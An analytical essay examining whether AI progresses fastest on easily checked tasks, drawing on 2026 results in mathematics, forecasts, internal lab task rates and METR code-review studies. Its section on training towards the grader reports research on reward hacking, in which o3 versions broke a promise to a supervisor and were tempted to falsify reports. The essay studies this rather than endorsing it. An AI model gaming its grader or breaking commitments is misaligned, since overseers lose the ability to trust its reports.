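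In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao called checking the map "an extremely quick verification" but thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. More than a thousand coefficients in the determinant must be zero, far more than there are coefficients to adjust. A graded score wouldn't obviously help either. Many ordinary reversible maps have a constant determinant, so rewarding maps for having a nearly constant determinant could lead the search to those instead.

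The counterexample therefore meets Wei's first four criteria but probably not the fifth, so his forecast for "the next few years" didn't cover it. His broader, undated prediction did, but only if a counterexample existed, and nobody knew at the time whether one did.

Other results of 2026 took far more work to check. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which describes how the maximum number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart in a plane grows as points are added without limit. Because the conjecture is about unlimited growth, no single arrangement of points can refute it. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026).

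In November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so the work of multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers grows roughly as *n*^2.25. The proof relies partly on a faster method that OpenAI published in October and that outside researchers have since proved independently. It also shows that no method can do better, which an example can't establish. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how the exponent was put into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, also appeared in November. Computers had already confirmed the hypothesis in trillions of cases, but it covers infinitely many, so only a proof could settle it.

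A proof in Lean is quick to check, but a long proof in ordinary mathematical prose is not. If ease of checking largely decided the order in which AI solves open problems, simple counterexamples should have come well before long proofs. But the long disproof of the unit distance conjecture came two months before the simple counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. This is weak evidence because there are so few results, but it doesn't support using the law to rank problems within mathematics.

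The law was more accurate in comparing mathematics with other fields. In 2025 Karpathy named maths as an area where AI might pass the top experts, and within about a year AI was settling questions that experts had failed to settle for decades. These problems are also evidence against the idea that AI succeeds at long checkable tasks only because those tasks are easy to divide, since finding the right smaller steps in a proof is often the hard part.

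### Cotra's scored forecasts

In January 2026, Cotra made two predictions for each of five kinds of task, one she thought about 80 percent likely to come true during the year and one about 20 percent likely. She scored them in August, with a lot of help from two AI models, in another post on Planned Obsolescence (2026). The table shows her verdicts as of 13 August.

| Kind of task | About 80% likely | Verdict | About 20% likely | Verdict |
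|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit" |
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones on sale | Probably done | Make a text game or visual novel as good as a named favourite | Not done |
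| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not done, but on track | Make a film of festival standard lasting over ten minutes | Not done, but possible by the end of the year |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Far from done |

Progress in maths was well ahead of Cotra's predictions, game play and game design were a little ahead, and video and logistics were roughly on track. Several AI systems earned full marks at the Olympiad. These results broadly match the law, and anyone who applied it in January could have predicted that AI would do better at maths than at weddings. But Cotra was measuring progress against her own expectations, so maths came out ahead partly because she had underestimated it.

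The logistics result fits Karpathy's conditions better than Wei's. A host can easily check whether a party stayed within budget and whether the guests got food they could eat. But an AI can't hold the same wedding a thousand times, and Cotra thinks agents' unreliability and poor judgment would cause serious trouble in a project of that size.

AI had not matched a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which wins are easy to count and a computer can restart at will. The result is weak evidence about Wei's claim, because Cotra's terms ruled out training a model specially for the game, and Wei says such training is what makes checkable tasks easier for AI. Cotra also notes that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI in all five categories.

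### OpenAI's own tasks

The work that OpenAI's researchers give to AI agents is a harder test, because nobody selected it to make a good benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish such work without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, the estimate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models and delivers their answers to users.

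Someone using Wei's criteria to rank these tasks beforehand could easily have put them in the opposite order. A faster version of serving code should give the same answers as the slower one, and a computer can measure its speed. Greenblatt's Redwood Research post lists similar work, writing an optimised version of a precisely specified design, among the easily checked parts of AI research. Monitoring is harder to check, because a problem the agent misses may go unnoticed for a long time or forever.

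One could also argue that serving code is harder to check than monitoring. The code may have to run across many machines under heavy use, which is expensive to test, whereas a training run produces measurements that can quickly confirm an alarm. That may be right, but it is an explanation after the fact, and the law could have been used to explain the reverse result just as well. A simpler explanation is that noticing a fault usually takes less work than writing complicated code. The monitoring figure may also be too high if some missed problems were never discovered.

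Greenblatt estimated that horizons on companies' internal tasks were two or three times shorter than on METR's, but by October the gap was probably wider, judging by OpenAI's figures. That month, agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. The October rates correspond to a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, while METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours in February.

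The difference looks much larger at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used models' scores on a general capabilities index to estimate their horizons on METR's tasks. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, and Naam found the gap was growing. These ratios compare an extrapolation with real work, and an 80 percent threshold is sensitive to the share of assigned tasks that nobody could complete as written. The easier checking of METR's tasks may explain part of the gap, but real work also tends to be less clearly specified and to depend more on knowledge of the company.

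METR's November update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Greenblatt had described the same difference in April.

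The forecasts about automating AI research are still open. Earlier in November, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a sign that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors, could be less than a year away, in time for Wei's guess of 2027. But capabilities could advance twice as fast while people still choose the research directions and judge the results, which are the parts of the work that are hardest to check.

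## Where does it mislead a forecaster?

### Tests leave out work that is hard to judge

Most measurements of AI ability come from tasks that someone found a practical way to grade. This weakens the evidence Wei draws from solved benchmarks, and newer tests have the same bias. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post from May 2026, calls a task "fuzzy" to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, because either the goal is unclear or it is hard to tell whether the work meets it. The post argues that METR's tasks include too few fuzzy ones. This matters more for longer tasks, because people's longer software projects contain more fuzzy work. A rising time horizon may therefore reflect progress on long tasks that are less fuzzy than usual.

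The tendency to build tests around easily checked tasks doesn't explain why models' scores on those tests rose so fast. But the law also implies that models improve more slowly at tasks that are hard to check, and if they had improved just as quickly at those, few existing tests would have shown it. Wei suspects that they haven't, based on anecdotal evidence that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand.

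The post also suggests a way to fill the gap. Before starting a job, an engineer saves a copy of the code and notes their rough plan. After the job, a model turns the notes into a full task description with grading conditions, and an AI agent attempts the job from the saved copy. Because the engineer has just done the work, they may be able to judge the agent's version in less than 5 percent of the time the job took. The method wouldn't cover the fuzziest work, such as exploratory research, unless it was part of a larger project with a clearer goal.

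### Passing the check and doing the job

One of Wei's examples of an easily checked task is writing the code for a website like Instagram. He says a team of engineers needs years to write it, but any layperson can quickly verify that the site works properly. A layperson can check only what is visible, such as whether an uploaded photo appears. They can't see whether a stranger could read their private messages, or whether the site would stay up with a hundred million people using it.

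In August 2025, METR measured a gap of this kind. It gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from earlier that year, 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent never saw the tests the developers had written for their own solutions, and its code passed all of them in 38 percent of attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and found none that the projects could have used as written.

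Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the original work took. So the agent saved some labour, but less than its test results implied. Both projects have unusually high standards, and METR's estimates of repair time were rough.

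METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, in March 2026. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software problems with automated tests, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A 34 percent acceptance rate, for example, would become 50 percent. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

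The five models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The newest dates from September 2025, so the figure of one half is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The faults became less serious over successive models. The acceptance rate for Opus 4 was barely higher than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's rejected changes worked and were only badly written. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. METR also points out that the agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments.

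Neither study shows that models are worse at the qualities that tests miss. A change that must meet several standards will fail more often than one that must meet a single standard, even if the model is equally good at meeting each of them. A model that met each of four independent standards 80 percent of the time would meet all four only 41 percent of the time.

Tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, developers often write tests to confirm one specific change, and such tests can reject a different solution that works. METR looked for such rejections and found them in only one of 27 problems, so the tests in its sample were mostly too lenient.

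Wei's best reply would be that these test suites fail his fourth criterion, low noise, because they don't track code quality closely enough. The results would then be consistent with the law, but the law would be harder to use for forecasting. It is easy to check whether a change passes a set of tests but not whether the maintainers will accept it, and both tasks look like programming with tests. Keles adds that two people would probably write different tests for the same system, because each has their own view of what it should do. Someone usually has to compare a check with expert review before anyone knows how much it misses.

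### Is checking usually easier than producing?

AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano have long disagreed, in part about how often a check misses something important. In 2024, Wentworth traced much of their disagreement about AI to what he understood as Christiano's belief that checking solutions is generally easy, so people can safely delegate a great deal of work, including making AI safe. Wentworth thinks most of the objects in his house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, are worse than they could be in ways he would never notice when buying them. Manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws if buyers don't notice them. For example, a desk and screen can hold someone's neck at a bad angle for months before the person works out why it hurts.

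Some readers objected that he had changed the claim. They said Christiano's position is that checking is easier than producing, not that checking is easy. Someone who overlooks the flaws in a chair would have even more trouble designing a better one.

Software security illustrates the disagreement between Christiano and Wentworth. It's very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but quite easy to confirm one that someone has pointed out. For Christiano, this is a reason for optimism, because a second AI can look for holes and people need only confirm what it finds. Wentworth worries about the holes that nobody points out. Confirming a hundred reported holes doesn't establish that there isn't another, and sometimes a single missed hole is enough to cause harm.

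The alignment researcher Jan Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce. But *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that developers optimise AI-written research for human approval more heavily than human research is, so its remaining errors will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A reviewer's record with human papers might therefore be a poor guide to how well they would evaluate AI-written ones.

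Wei's claim covers only tasks that are in fact easy to check, so it doesn't depend on whether either man is right. But if Wentworth is right, forecasters are classing too many tasks as easy to check.

### Training towards the grader

RL can widen the gap between passing a check and doing the job, because it rewards whatever the verifier accepts. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well without doing what the verifier was meant to measure. A related risk is that the model learns to work out what its grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, its behaviour will look the same as that of a model that follows their intentions.

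Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive points in an RL run that included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents about what its grader and another party preferred. One copy might learn that the grader liked one style of code and the users liked the opposite style, while a second copy learned the reverse. The measure was

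grader gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when the grader prefers B

where the other party always prefers the opposite style. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the gap grew between the early and late versions. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. RL had made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

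The researchers also tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

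The late version broke the promise close to 87 percent of the time even before it saw the documents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a known party, and the method usually identified the right one. It also measured a gap of 86 percentage points for a model trained in reward hacking, compared with 33 for the original. The o3 results come from a single training run, and the released model had safety training that these versions lacked. The results also concern what the model chose to do, not how capable it was, since a model that breaks its promise still finishes the task.

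A forecaster can't easily tell from a model's score how it will do on work with a different grader or none. More RL should raise scores on checkable tasks, as Wei expects, but some of the behaviour behind those scores may depend on what the model believes someone is grading. A better verifier reduces this problem by rewarding something closer to what the developers want, but it can't show how the model will act when it thinks nobody is checking.

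### Several kinds of hard

"Hard to verify" is an even looser label than "easy to verify", because checking can be hard for unrelated reasons.

| Obstacle | Example | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Comparing two ways of training a very large model | Cheaper computing, or small trials that predict the result |
| Delay | Judging a strategy memo before its advice has played out | Recording its predictions and scoring them months later |
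| Disagreement | Choosing the most promising approach to AI safety | Partial agreement on criteria |
| Scarce expertise | Marking a long proof written in ordinary prose | A model that marks as reliably as an expert |

At least one reader of a list of the kinds of hard-to-check tasks expects AI to automate the ones that are expensive to check much sooner than the others. This seems reasonable, since a developer can pay for expensive checks if the ability is valuable enough, and the price of computing tends to fall. When the difficulty is that experts disagree, paying more doesn't make them agree. Tasks that can only be checked after a delay fall somewhere in between. A memo that nobody can assess today may be fairly easy to assess in six months, and a company that keeps records can train on the outcomes, though it will get few rounds of training per year. Some questions, such as whether a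 line of research rests on sound concepts, may still be unanswered after two years.

How easily work can be checked varies even within one field. *Can we safely automate alignment research* divides the field into "number-go-up" tasks (raising a measured score), experimental work that resembles normal science, and conceptual research. People have a good record of evaluating normal science, although it is harder to judge than a score. For conceptual research they mostly have to think about the argument, which is a much weaker test. A forecast for "alignment research" as a whole would average over all three.

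Wei's criteria also don't mention that some tasks are unsafe to verify, an obstacle described in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. The most direct test of a method for controlling a superintelligent AI would be to build one and see whether the method works, but a failure could be catastrophic. Even if the result were quick and beyond dispute, developers couldn't use it as a training signal.

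Wei lists speed, scale and agreement as separate properties, which avoids some of this confusion. A forecaster who reduces the list to one label can miss that two tasks that are both "hard to verify" may become trainable many years apart.

### Tasks that become checkable

In 2026, a researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, two players debate which digit a handwritten image shows, before a simple judge that sees only six of its pixels. The players take turns revealing those pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each chooses its moves by searching ahead. A correct program has to train the judge and run the game.

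The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program and gave each model three attempts. With pass-or-fail marking, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, when the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Counting the requirements met showed improvement from GPT-3.5 onwards. GPT-3.5 could define the digit classifier but made conceptual mistakes elsewhere. o1 was the first model to build a genuine search, in one of its three attempts. Programs by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns that made the two players cooperate. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

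The same 14 requirements would have been of little use for training in 2023, because nearly all attempts were so bad that the requirements could hardly have separated better ones from worse. An observer might have concluded that the task was unsuited to verifiable rewards, when the obstacle was the quality of the attempts. A low starting pass rate can therefore make a task look less checkable than it is.

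One task and three attempts per model are too few to show how common the pattern is, and the apparent smoothness depends partly on how one person divided the task into 14 parts. Reproducing a published experiment also gives the model a fixed target, so it doesn't test the judgment about what to try next, which Greenblatt found to be improving more slowly.

Developers now use similar lists, called rubrics, as rewards in training. A rubric for a medical answer might give three points for naming the likely cause, two for saying when to see a doctor and one for plain language. Another model usually checks which criteria the answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that ordinary RLVR is a special case in which the rubric's only criterion is matching the known answer.

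Rubrics can help even when an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes one project that used them to penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would have missed. Another project combined automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions, which worked better than either alone. Researchers have also used experts' rubrics to evaluate research replication and high-stakes professional work, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026). But a model that applies a rubric makes mistakes, and a model trained against it with RL will tend to exploit them. Somebody also has to choose the criteria and their weights, so a rubric for poetry gives consistent marks but doesn't settle what makes a poem moving.

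Four days after Jason Wei's post, there was an early sign that RL could work on tasks without automatic checks. OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary prose. Alexander Wei, a researcher on the project, said that such proofs are hard to verify and that progress on them required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. He didn't explain in the announcement what the new rewards were.

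This apparent counterexample can be reconciled with the law, since mathematicians generally agree on whether a proof is correct. Proofs were hard to check because an expert had to read several pages, and a sufficiently good model judge can remove that obstacle. Jason Wei had already argued that preparation can make a task easier to check. On this reading, written proofs became easier to check, and training followed. Even so, a forecaster who had classed proofs as hard to verify in early July 2025 would have been wrong within the month. To use the law well, a forecaster has to predict which checks developers will manage to build.

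If AI improved at a task that training had no good way to check, that would count against the law. Karpathy expects such abilities to come only from generalisation, meaning skills that carry over from other tasks, or from imitation, which he considers weaker. A test case could be a general-purpose language model learning to design new proteins that bind to a chosen target, because only slow laboratory tests can confirm that a protein binds.

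If developers had trained the model against fast, imperfect computer predictions of binding, part of the task would have become quick to check, though imperfectly. If the model's skill came from reading biology and from reinforcement learning on other subjects, how easily proteins can be checked would have mattered little, and a forecaster who relied on the law would have wrongly expected slow progress.
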